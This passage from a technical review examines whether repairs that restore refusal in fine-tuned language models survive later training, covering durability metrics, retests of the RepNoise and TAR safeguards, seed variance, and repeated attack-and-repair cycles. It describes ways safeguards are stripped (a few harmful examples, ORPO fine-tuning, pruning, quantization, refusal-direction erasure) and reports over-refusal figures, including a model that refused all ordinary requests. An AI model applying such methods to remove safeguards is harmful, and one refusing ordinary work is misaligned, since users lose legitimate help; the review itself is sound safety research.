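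The requirement that the model stay useful prevents two mistakes. One is to credit a model that refuses everything. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on examples that all had the same fixed refusal as the answer. No harmful request succeeded against it, but it also refused all 200 ordinary test instructions, compared with 3% before that training. The other mistake is to count a badly damaged model as a successful attack. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without limiting the loss of ability, the version they found scored 18% on a knowledge test, down from 59%. A model that damaged may agree to harmful requests without being able to help with them.

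Budgets are hard to compare across papers. A step is one update to the weights, based on a batch of examples, and batch sizes vary. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 examples per step uses 64,000 examples, while 500 steps with 8 per step use 4,000. Some researchers count tokens, computing power or effort instead. Even a large number of steps may be a small obstacle in practice, since Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

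### Results that look like durability

A high refusal rate immediately after a repair is the value of D at *k* = 0. That value is the same for every kind of later change, so it can't show whether the repair will last. Guo and colleagues restored refusal with fifty examples, which showed that recovery needs little data, but they did not train the recovered models again to test whether it lasts.

Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply, is also separate from whether a repair lasts. *NeST* (2026) presents a repair that adjusts groups of neurons linked to safety, and tests it on ten fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning had raised the average success rate of jailbreaks from 44.5% to 53.8%, and the repair made all ten models safer. But the attacker in this test can only write prompts and can't change the repaired weights, so the test doesn't show whether the repair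 would survive further fine-tuning.

A defence that works against prompts can still fail after fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking helped stop models from using dangerous information that an attacker had put in the prompt, but it no longer did so when the attacker fine-tuned the model first.

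Antidote, the repair that deletes weights, is known for a different kind of robustness, which is to changes in the fine-tuning that comes before the repair. Huang and colleagues varied that fine-tuning, then pruned and scored each model. As the harmful share of the fine-tuning data rose from 5% to 50%, the harmful score after Antidote rose only from 61.2 to 64.5. With Lisa, a defence that works during fine-tuning, it rose from 60.9 to 72.1. The number of passes through the data also made little difference to Antidote. The learning rate mattered more, with a harmful score of 53.5 at the lowest rate and 68.8 at the highest.

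These experiments show that Antidote works on models that fine-tuning has damaged in different ways, which is useful to a company that can't control its customers' settings. Huang and colleagues did no further training after the pruning, so their results can't show how long the repair lasts.

### Four tests of increasing severity

Tests of durability differ in how much freedom they give the person who changes the model.

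In **benign training**, someone trains the repaired model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose, without looking for the run that does the most damage. The average result and the spread between runs therefore matter most. The choice of data can decide the outcome. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on two public instruction datasets, and then on the same questions with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers did far less harm to its refusal. A tester who chooses data close to what the model would write anyway could make almost any repair look durable.

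In **harmful training**, the attacker fine-tunes the repaired model on harmful data but does not try to get around the repair. Ten harmful examples were enough to break the aligned models that Asif and Amiri tested, so a repair that fails after ten may be no weaker than the original refusal training. To find out, a tester must train the repaired model and the original aligned model on the same data for the same number of steps.

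**An adaptive attacker** knows the repair method and designs the attack around it. Such an attacker can try many attacks and keep the one that works best, so an average is the wrong summary. The relevant figure is the worst case:

D_worst(*k*) = the lowest R(Mₖ) over all attacks within the budget that leave U(Mₖ) ≥ *u*

Lee and colleagues, for example, searched for attacker settings that would both defeat their own repair and hide the tampering from a detector.

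Changes that need no training include pruning, which deletes weights, as Antidote does; quantization, which stores each weight less precisely; and merging, which combines the weights of two models. Erasing the refusal direction and deleting an adapter that contains the repair also need no training. A budget for these changes can't be set in training steps, so a tester might instead state the share of weights deleted or the number of bits kept. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning and have not yet tested pruning, merging and quantization as attacks on safeguards designed to resist tampering.

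The last test is the most severe because it allows any edit to the model, and some edits take very little work. But it doesn't always do the most damage. Hossain and colleagues tried an attack that disturbs a model's internal signals while it answers, and on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters it did less harm than hostile fine-tuning. The edits also don't have to come from an attacker, since people routinely quantize models to fit them on smaller computers.

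### Two safeguards that failed when retested

A model that survives a severe test can still fail a milder one. The clearest evidence comes from *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which retested two safeguards that developers install before releasing a model. These safeguards are not repairs, but repairs are tested the same way, by changing the model's weights and measuring how much protection remains, so the same problems arise.

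The first safeguard, RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful material resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second, TAR, simulates attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. The TAR paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), claims resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues tested the version of TAR meant to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so they measured accuracy on biosecurity questions instead of refusal. Each question had four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

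The RepNoise developers' code had always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues' first change was to shuffle the examples and run each attack five times. At two of the developers' learning rates, the most harmful run was almost as harmful as an attack on the undefended model. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Over five runs, the highest accuracy for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

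Other small changes had similar effects:

- Replacing the developers' own training code with a widely used standard trainer made attacks on both safeguards succeed more consistently.
- A different schedule for the learning rate turned an unreliable attack on TAR into one that reliably recovered most of the lost accuracy.
- Putting the questions in the model's usual chat format, and reading its full answers, raised the accuracy of the first released version of TAR from about 25% to over 45% with no fine-tuning at all.

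TAR's developers released a second version that no longer had the last problem. But it often produced nonsense when asked basic questions such as what microbiology is, and it scored 4.8% on school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied with general harmful requests more often, with the rate on one set rising from 4.3% to 18.8%.

Harmless training broke both safeguards as well. After training on 100 harmless examples, RepNoise's model largely went back to answering harmful questions. TAR's model recovered much of its biosecurity accuracy after training on text that the safeguard was supposed to leave alone. That text shouldn't have taught the model the missing knowledge, so TAR had probably hidden the knowledge without removing it. RepNoise's result also shows why a model that has passed a test with harmful training data should still be tested with harmless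 data.

Qi and colleagues also criticize TAR's developers for averaging results over 28 attacks in their main table. Most of the attacks were variations on the same fine-tuning run. Only two used LoRA, and both succeeded. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 60%, for example, the mean would be 27.5%. That would look like a success for the defence, even though an attacker needs only one attack that works.

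They recommend that developers state exactly which changes a safeguard should withstand. They compare this to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes, where TL-15 means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. For a repair, the equivalent might be "keeps 90% refusal through 500 steps of benign LoRA training". Anyone who claims resistance to attackers should also test attacks designed for that particular defence, repeat them with different random seeds, use more than one measure of safety and check how the defence affects the model's ordinary abilities.

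The study covers only two safeguards, but later work supports its main conclusion. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) also reports that researchers could easily undo defences built to resist tampering. In a 2026 review of the field, Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most for training-based defences. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, and their models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile training. But those models lacked the knowledge to begin with, and Casper and colleagues note that filtering hasn't made refusal itself more durable.

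Hossain and colleagues have done the most to put the advice into practice. In their benchmark, they test about 40 settings for each pairing of a model and an attack. Their results also show how much a defence's measured success can depend on the attack's budget. They tuned a pre-release defence called Booster against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps and data that was 2% harmful. On Qwen3-8B, the harmfulness score after this attack was 0.07 with Booster and 0.56 without it. Under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence tuned this way, including Booster. All seven defences in the benchmark act before release, so it has no comparable figures for repairs.

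### How much scores vary by chance

Even careful testers can mistake chance for a real difference. Fraser and colleagues measured this on 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the two instruction datasets for five passes each, saved a checkpoint after every pass and repeated each run with five random seeds. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

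In the most extreme case, two Llama models that differed only in their random seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, a gap of about 40 requests. A researcher who tested one repair with the first seed and another with the second could easily credit the first repair with an improvement that came from luck.

A model can also give different answers to the same request. Fraser and colleagues saw one model refuse to insult Asian students the first time and write a racist attack the next. Part of this variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, it always chooses the most likely word. The study tested temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always made the Llama models more harmful on average, but their ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single run might have shown the opposite. It had no clear effect on the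 Mistral models.

A single model's scores also varied across five tests at the higher temperature, generally more after fine-tuning than before. This is a problem for research on repairs, because every model it studies has been fine-tuned. A durability test adds another round of training with its own random seed, so its results may vary even more.

Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating both the training and the measurement, changing one thing at a time and testing at every setting that users can choose. They acknowledge that this takes many runs, and suggest that five runs of one model may be more useful than one run each of five models. Comparing repairs this way would mean applying each one to several fine-tuned copies and training every copy again with several seeds. A difference of a few points between single runs is very weak evidence that one repair lasts longer than another.

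### Measuring the whole course of training

Most tests measure a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that this misses an important difference. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses has resisted much longer than one that collapses at step 50, but both can have the same final score. They therefore test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combine two measurements at each step *t*:

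TRS(*t*) = Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*)

The product is high only if the model is both safe and capable at the same time. If safety is 0.8 and capability is 0.5, the score is 0.40. The overall result, which they call the tamper resistance integral, is the area under this curve:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(*t*) d*t*

where T is the length of the attack. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack and not raw areas.

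The experiments measure safety as the share of biosecurity questions a model gets wrong, and capability as its average accuracy on three general tests. They don't measure refusal, but a tester could substitute the refusal rate for the safety score. They compare eleven models, including three versions of Llama 3 8B with built-in defences.

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (highest score) | 0.358 |
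| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR (lowest score) | 0.145 |

TAR scored low because its capability collapsed, averaging only 0.144. Its safety score of 0.917 is suspiciously high, since a model guessing at random on four-option questions would get 75% wrong and score 0.75. TAR's model was right only about 8% of the time, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. This agrees with the nonsense that Qi and colleagues saw. Multiplying safety by capability correctly stops the model from getting credit for such failures.

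Smaller differences in the table are much weaker evidence. The model defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training, scored 0.005 better than the undefended model, but halving the number of examples per step changed the undefended model's score by 0.022. The undefended model is also from a slightly later release than the defended ones, and each test had only 100 questions. The results give no good reason to think this defence helped.

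Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that scores sometimes recovered partway through an attack before falling again. Some of this movement may be noise, since there were so few questions, but it is another reason to distrust a measurement taken at a single point in the attack.

The integral can also hide differences between repairs. Suppose capability stays at 0.8 throughout a 500-step run. One repaired model refuses 90% of harmful requests for the first 250 steps and none afterwards, while another refuses 45% throughout. Refusal rate times capability averages 0.36 for both. A company that plans 200 steps of further training should prefer the first model, but it couldn't tell that from the single score. Publishing the refusal rate and the usefulness score at every checkpoint would let readers look up the results for their own training budget.

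## Restored refusal under further training

The main argument against durability reaches its conclusion without retraining any repaired model:

1. A repair returns a model to roughly its aligned state.
2. In that state, a model loses its refusal after little further training.
3. A repair adds no resistance that the aligned model lacked.
4. The repaired model will therefore lose its refusal again after little further training.

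Most of the weight falls on the claim that a repair adds no resistance. Two models can refuse the same requests today and still have different weights, so one of them may go on refusing for longer. If both receive *k* steps of the same kind of training *c*, the added resistance is the difference in their durability:

A(*c*, *k*) = D_repaired(*c*, *k*) − D_aligned(*c*, *k*)

Suppose that 500 steps of training on customer emails cut an aligned model's refusal rate from 98% to 60%. If the same training cuts a repaired copy's rate from 95% to 60%, A is zero and the argument holds. If the copy's rate falls only to 80%, A is 0.20, so the repair has added some lasting refusal. If it falls to 45%, A is −0.15, and the repair has left refusal more fragile than it was originally.

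Few researchers have measured whether restored refusal survives further training. The main results for RESTA, Safe LoRA, Antidote, Panacea, SPECTRA, SLDR and HyperSafe come from models tested immediately after the repair. In two papers, researchers continued training after a repair. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) reapplied Safe LoRA after each of three harmless fine-tunes. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked and repaired a single model five times. Neither study was designed to measure how long a repair lasts, so much of the evidence is indirect.

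### How close repairs come to the aligned state

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide the closest match in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They fine-tuned three aligned models on Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, and then repaired them with extra training. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the repair lowered it to 1.0%. When they started the model's answer with harmful text, the model carried on 47.4% of the time before any fine-tuning, 44.5% after their repair and 73.4% after another method, Safe LoRA.

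Other repairs work much less well. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, applied Safe LoRA to Mistral-7B after three harmless fine-tunes. The model answered 52.1% of harmful requests before the fine-tuning, 69.6% after it, and 72.4% after the repair. The threshold was part of the problem. In a separate run, raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the rate from 77.5% to 50.4%.

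Repair training can also do harm. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2 on safe answers even though it had resisted most of the attacks and needed little repair. Several of the training methods made it less safe.

A fine-tuned model may refuse the same requests as the original through a different internal mechanism. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado erased the refusal direction from the original Llama-3-8B, which removed 69% of its refusals of harmful requests. Versions fine-tuned on refusals alongside three new tasks refused practically every harmful test request, and erasing their own refusal direction removed only 6% of those refusals. The researchers tested a single layer, so a different direction may have produced the refusals. They also added the refusals during fine-tuning, whereas a repair adds them afterwards. Still, training on refusals evidently need not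 restore the original mechanism.

The best repairs return a model's behaviour to roughly its aligned state. But later training changes the weights, and the repaired model's weights may still be quite different from the aligned model's.

### How easily aligned models lose refusal

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can break refusal in some aligned models, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it in many. How much training this takes depends heavily on the model, what it learned before and the fine-tuning data.

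Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. Every sequence left the model answering more harmful requests than before. In Llama, the rate rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Training on the science questions first raised it only to 10.4%, but sequences that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average. Gemma-2-9B's rate rose less, from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

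Gemma-2 also resisted some training meant to make it unsafe. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* used 390 harmful questions with answers as attack data. After LoRA training on this data, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 74% of test questions and Gemma-2 to only 9%. But a different training method, ORPO, raised Gemma-2's rate to 80%. So an aligned model may resist one training method well, but an attacker who can choose the method has a good chance of finding one that works.

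Ji and colleagues, in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), offer a general explanation, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, since text that a model predicts well takes less information to store. They argue that when further training disturbs the model, its fit to the alignment dataset worsens far more than its fit to the vastly larger pretraining dataset, so its behaviour moves back towards what it learned in pretraining. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu's summary of the work, this tendency is stronger in larger models.

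If the elasticity hypothesis is right, later training should undo a repair sooner than it would undo the original alignment, because a repair that trains on ten or a hundred refusals uses far less data than even the original alignment. This would support the claim that repairs add no resistance to further training.

However, the account gives only the direction and relative speed of change, not the number of training steps, so a developer can't use it to work out whether a repair will last through the next customer's fine-tuning job. It doesn't fit repairs such as RESTA well, because they copy back a change that a much larger alignment process produced, without adding a new dataset. It also doesn't explain why the same science questions did so much more damage at the end of a sequence than at the beginning. The tests of continued training described here all used models of at most 9 billion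 parameters, so they can't show whether repairs do fail faster in larger ones.

### Stock refusals and natural ones

Elasticity concerns the amount of data, but what the data teaches the model to say also affects how long refusal lasts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues started with three pretrained models that had no refusal training. They trained each on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, and varied only the answers to the harmful ones:

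- **Fixed refusals** came from a short list of stock sentences of the "Sorry, I cannot help with that" kind.
- **Standard answers** were whatever the developer's own chat version of the model replied.
- **Natural answers** explained why the particular request was harmful and steered the user elsewhere. The researchers got these by asking the chat version to analyse the harm. In two of the three models, they first weakened its habit of opening with a stock refusal.

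They then trained every model on 10,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer before and after this training, averaged over three runs.

| Pretrained model | Fixed refusals | Standard answers | Natural answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
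| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on natural answers ended up safest in all three cases, partly because they started out safer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful rate rose more after natural answers (30 points) than after fixed refusals (26 points). A fairer measure is the share of initially safe answers that stayed safe. That share was 58% with natural answers and 50% with fixed refusals in Qwen, 33% and 18% in Mistral, and 61% and 35% in Llama. By this measure, repairs made with natural answers lasted longer, although most of the models still ended up answering the majority of harmful requests.

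The advantage of natural answers also held on different data. When the researchers continued training two of the Llama versions on maths problems, the refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% in the version repaired with natural answers and from 60.6% to 16.2% in the version repaired with fixed refusals.

Zhang and colleagues think stock refusals are fragile because the model learns them as an isolated trick. In one experiment they trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, and in another with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. The model learned to reproduce either text almost perfectly within about 100 steps. The initial gradient, which measures how strongly an example would change the weights, was 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for the unrelated sentence. It was only 7.3 for natural answers, because they are already close to what the model would write.

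They measure this closeness by perplexity under the original pretrained model:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p* over the tokens of the answer)

where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. A model that gave every token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. For Llama-3-8B, the average was 38.4 after training on fixed refusals and 3.6 after natural answers. Lower perplexity went with better retention, but only moderately. The correlation between perplexity and the later rise in harmfulness was 0.49 to 0.67 within each model and 0.28 across all of them.

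In another test, Zhang and colleagues had Alpaca-7B write many answers to each request, kept the safe ones, and compared rules for choosing which to train on. Choosing at random gave the safest model at first, with a harmful rate of 11.9%, compared with 14.8% for choosing the answers with the lowest perplexity. After further training on harmless data, the order reversed, with harmful rates of 61.0% for random choice and 58.6% for low perplexity. A developer who chose between the two by their initial harmful rates would therefore have picked the less durable method, though the gap is small and this is a single comparison.

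These experiments install safety in a model that has none, while a repair restores it in a model that keeps much of its earlier alignment, so applying the findings to repairs is an inference. It is reasonable for repairs that train on refusals, because the quickest of these use only ten to fifty short, similar refusals, the kind of answer that proved fragile here. RESTA, Safe LoRA and SPECTRA don't train on refusals, but they try to restore the refusal behavior the developer originally built. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that behavior is also largely a stock phrase, since half the model's replies to harmful requests begin with the same five words.

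The comparison also leaves the cause uncertain. The natural answers for Llama averaged 117 words, while those from the chat version with its refusal habit intact averaged 36, so the models trained on natural answers saw far more safety text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of length, relevance to the request and closeness to the model's usual writing. An advocate of elasticity could reply that the longer answers mattered only because they made the dataset larger.

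Either way, it is too strong to say that repairs never add resistance. How much a repair adds probably depends on what the model learns from it, and a developer could improve a repair by replacing stock refusals with specific explanations. This may have a drawback, though. Zhang and colleagues' Llama model gave highly specific harmful detail in 5.2% of its answers after natural training, compared with 4.0% after training on fixed refusals, even though the naturally trained version was safer by their broader measures.

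### Training past the aligned state

Bach and colleagues' repair offers the best reason to think that a repair could add resistance to further training. They observe that alignment mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Later in the answer, an aligned model still favours much the same words as its pretrained version, which is why writing the start of a harmful answer for it works so well at getting it to continue. At each position in an answer to a harmful request, their method penalizes the 100 tokens that the pretrained model favours most strongly compared with the aligned one.

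The model also learns from an artificial teacher that exaggerates the effect of alignment. Each token gets a raw score, called a logit, and the teacher's score is

teacher = 1.2 × aligned − 0.2 × pretrained

If the aligned model gives the word "Sorry" a score of 5 and the pretrained model gives it 2, the teacher's score is 6 − 0.4 = 5.6. This is higher than the aligned model's own score, so the training target goes beyond the aligned state rather than just restoring it.

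Bach and colleagues tested whether the method helps refusal last by applying it to undamaged aligned models and then fine-tuning them on Dolly. The table compares these models with untreated ones given the same fine-tuning.

| Model | Harmful answers, untreated | Harmful answers, treated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.7% | 13.8% |
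| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 10.7% | 4.7% |

This is added resistance in the sense of A, at least for one pass through a harmless dataset, but it was shown only in aligned models treated before any damage. The recovery experiment, in which the same method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's harmful rate to 1.0%, tested the model only straight after the repair. The method can therefore repair a damaged model and strengthen an intact one, but nobody has yet shown it doing both to the same model. Some of the resistance would probably carry over, since the training is the same. Retraining the recovered models on Dolly would settle this with little extra work.

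LoX (low-rank extrapolation) finds the main directions in which alignment moved a model's weights and shifts them further in those directions. Later fine-tuning then has to undo that extra shift before refusal starts to fail.

LoX's calculation is close to RESTA's. If RESTA added back more of the safety vector than fine-tuning had removed, the repaired model would have the kind of surplus LoX is meant to create. RESTA as tested doesn't seem to produce a surplus, since its LoRA-tuned models were still less safe after the repair than before fine-tuning. A developer could add back a larger share, but at some point the model would probably refuse too much or become less capable. Because LoX is applied to an aligned model before fine-tuning, it supports the possibility that a repair could add resistance to further training, but it provides little evidence about existing repairs.

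### Sequences of ordinary fine-tunes

A company may fine-tune the same model repeatedly as its needs change. It can repair the model's refusal once after the last round, repair it after every round, or protect it throughout training.

Guo, Wu and Yiu compared several of these policies on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they trained on medical, legal and coding data in turn. They later extended some of the runs to finance and science. Their safety score is the average of three measures, scaled from 0 to 100: the refusal rate on harmful requests, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias. The unprotected model lost more safety with each of the first three tasks:

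| Policy | Start | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data in every task | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

They also reapplied Safe LoRA after every task. Right after the third repair, at the end of the coding stage, the model scored 61.3, which is much better than 43.6 but 30 points below where it began. Repeated repair slowed the loss but didn't return the model to its aligned state, and the damage that each repair missed seems to have built up. The published figure for Safe LoRA covers only the end of the sequence, so it doesn't show how much of each repair the next task undid.

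SafeAnchor, their own method, protects refusal during training. It first works out which directions in the LoRA weights most affect the model's answers to a set of safety examples. It then removes the part of each training update *g* that lies along those directions:

g′ = g − Πg

where Π projects onto the safety directions. If the only safety direction were the first axis, an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). Safe LoRA does nearly the opposite, because it treats the directions of alignment as safe to move in, while SafeAnchor treats any movement along a safety direction as a risk.

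SafeAnchor relaxes the projection in layers that matter less for safety, because removing the whole component in every layer lowered task performance by 4.4 points. After each task it measures the refusal rate and trains the model on safety data for 200 steps if the rate has fallen by more than 5%. Projection raised the final score from 43.6 to 82.4, and the corrective training added only 1.5 points.

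The comparison between policies is more trustworthy than the absolute scores, which seem high. A starting average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74%, even if the model refused every harmful request and showed no bias. Bach and colleagues measured 37.2% for the same model on a test of the same name. Researchers can score that test in more than one way, which may explain the gap.

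Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give a clearer picture of refusal itself. They kept a set of 500 safety examples, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers, and mixed it into every task of 5,000 examples. The model could learn from this set in two ways:

loss = task loss + β × (loss on the written answers) + α × (squared distance from the original model's logits)

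Setting β to 1 and α to 0 trains the model to copy the supplied refusals and helpful answers, while setting α to 1 and β to 0 trains it to keep responding to the safety examples as the original model did. The table gives averages for Llama-3-8B over three task orders. The two over-refusal columns use different sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Policy | Harmful requests answered | Over-refusal, harder set | Over-refusal, easier set |
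|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| No protection | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Safe LoRA after training | 20.3% | 43.7% | – |
| Copying supplied answers at every step | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Matching the original model at every step | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Both at every step | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Using safety data at every step clearly outperformed Safe LoRA on harmful requests, and task scores stayed about the same as without protection. Over-refusal is harder to judge because the original Llama-3 already refused most of the harder set of harmless requests. Fine-tuning had removed most of this over-refusal, and every policy that restored refusal of harmful requests also restored some refusal of harmless ones. In two runs on Mistral, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless safety examples reduced over-refusal on the harder set by 11 to 15 points but raised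 the share of harmful requests answered by 1 to 6 points.

The comparison somewhat favours the safety data because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not tune Safe LoRA's threshold for each model and applied the method to updates from finished training runs. No training followed the repairs, so these figures measure how well a late repair works, not how long it lasts.

The size of the advantage also differs between the two studies. In the SafeAnchor experiments, mixing in 10% safety data gave a final score of 64.8, only 3.5 points above repeated Safe LoRA. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, a similar proportion of safety data left Llama-3 safer than it was originally. The safety data came from different collections, and the SafeAnchor score includes truthfulness and bias, which practice at refusing wouldn't necessarily improve. A company can't assume that a fixed percentage of safety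 data will be enough.

Matching the original model preserves its faults as well as its strengths. Mistral-7B originally answered 52.1% of harmful requests, and it still answered 46.7% after three tasks with this protection. Copying supplied refusals reduced the rate to 1.0%. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared matching with several other ways of preserving earlier learning during a single fine-tune, and found that it gave the best results on both harmless data and data with harmful examples mixed in. But the model they matched had just received safety training, because they considered a service that aligns the model itself before fine-tuning.

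### Five rounds of attack and repair

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* comes closest to measuring A directly under hostile training. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their 390 harmful questions, with harmful answers marked as preferred and refusals as rejected. They then repaired it with 950 pairs from a public safety dataset, with the safer answer preferred. They repeated the cycle five times with the same data and tested the model on 1,900 harmful questions after each stage. Three other models judged each answer, and the majority decided whether it was unsafe.

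The repair worked well at first, but over successive rounds of attack and repair, attacks tended to produce a smaller share of unsafe answers and repairs tended to leave a larger share. The model's average score on knowledge, maths, reading and common-sense tests also declined modestly.

The first attack targets the aligned model, and each later attack targets a repaired one. Later attacks used the same data but produced fewer unsafe answers, so the repaired models were somewhat more resistant than the original, and A was slightly positive. This is evidence against the claim that a repair adds nothing, but something other than the repair may explain the result. If the repair had specifically strengthened refusal, it should have kept working as well as before, but it weakened along with the attack. The simpler explanation is that the model became harder to change in either direction. Each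 stage adds its own update to the earlier ones, so traces of every attack and repair remain in the weights.

Two variations support this reading. With a weaker repair dataset of 500 pairs, the first repair lowered the unsafe rate only from 74% to 63%. The rate then settled at about 77%, and neither attack nor repair changed it much, so the model had become resistant to further training while still unsafe. In the other variation, the researchers repaired the model with the attack's own data, swapping the preferred and rejected answers. This was the most effective repair of the three, but the same drift appeared, so training on the reversed data did not undo the attack's training.

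The small gain in resistance does little for someone who relies on the repair, because the attack could still make the repaired model unsafe again, and successive repairs gradually restored less safety. The argument's conclusion therefore still holds in this test, even though one of its premises isn't strictly true.

The choice of training method affected both sides. Zhang and colleagues compared six, and two of them learn from pairs of answers. DPO (direct preference optimization) compares the model with a copy saved before training. If *c* is the preferred answer, *r* the rejected one, *p* the model's current probability for an answer and p₀ the saved copy's, then

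DPO loss = −log σ(β [log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − log(p(r)/p₀(r))])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Only the relative change matters. Suppose that *c* starts with a probability of 0.01 and *r* with 0.04. Doubling the first and halving the second improves the ratio between them by a factor of 4. Leaving *c* at 0.01 and cutting *r* to 0.01 improves it by the same factor, so DPO can succeed by making the rejected answer unlikely, without making the preferred one any likelier.

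ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds ordinary imitation:

ORPO loss = −log p(c) + λ × (a penalty that shrinks as *c* becomes likelier relative to *r*)

The first term is satisfied only if the model actually learns to produce *c*.

ORPO trains a model both to stop refusing and to give the harmful answer. An attacker needs both, which helps explain why ORPO was the most effective attack. On Gemma-2, the unsafe rate was 80% after the ORPO attack and 23% after DPO. The researchers also looked at which words Gemma-2 favoured at each layer for one violent request. After the DPO attack, the model favoured words of hesitation, such as "not sure", in place of words of apology. After ORPO, it favoured harmful words from about layer 30 onwards.

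DPO was generally the best repair method for Llama-3.1-8B, although it worked less well on models that the attacker had broken with LoRA and reduced the model's usefulness more than other methods did. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to the data defenders have. The rejected answers in the attack data were all similar refusals, while safety datasets contain many different answers, and the preferred answer in each pair is only safer than the other. A model that imitates the preferred answers may learn their wording and miss what makes them safer. DPO learns only from the contrast between the two answers, which may carry over better to new requests. Zhang and colleagues examined the model's internals only after attacks, so their explanation of repair is plausible but untested.

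The five rounds used ORPO for both the attacks and the repairs, so they don't show how long the stronger DPO repairs would last. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, DPO reduced Mistral-7B-Instruct's harmful rate to 0.06%, but fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless Alpaca instructions then raised it to 75.4%.

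## Attackers who know the repair method

In the five rounds of attack and repair, nobody changed the attack to suit the repair, as an adaptive attacker would. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) set a standard for testing against such attackers. The tester builds the attack after the defence is complete, using everything known about it and limited only by the stated restrictions on what an attacker can do. If the defence later changes, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and a tester has to build a new one.

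### What the attacker knows and when the attacker moves

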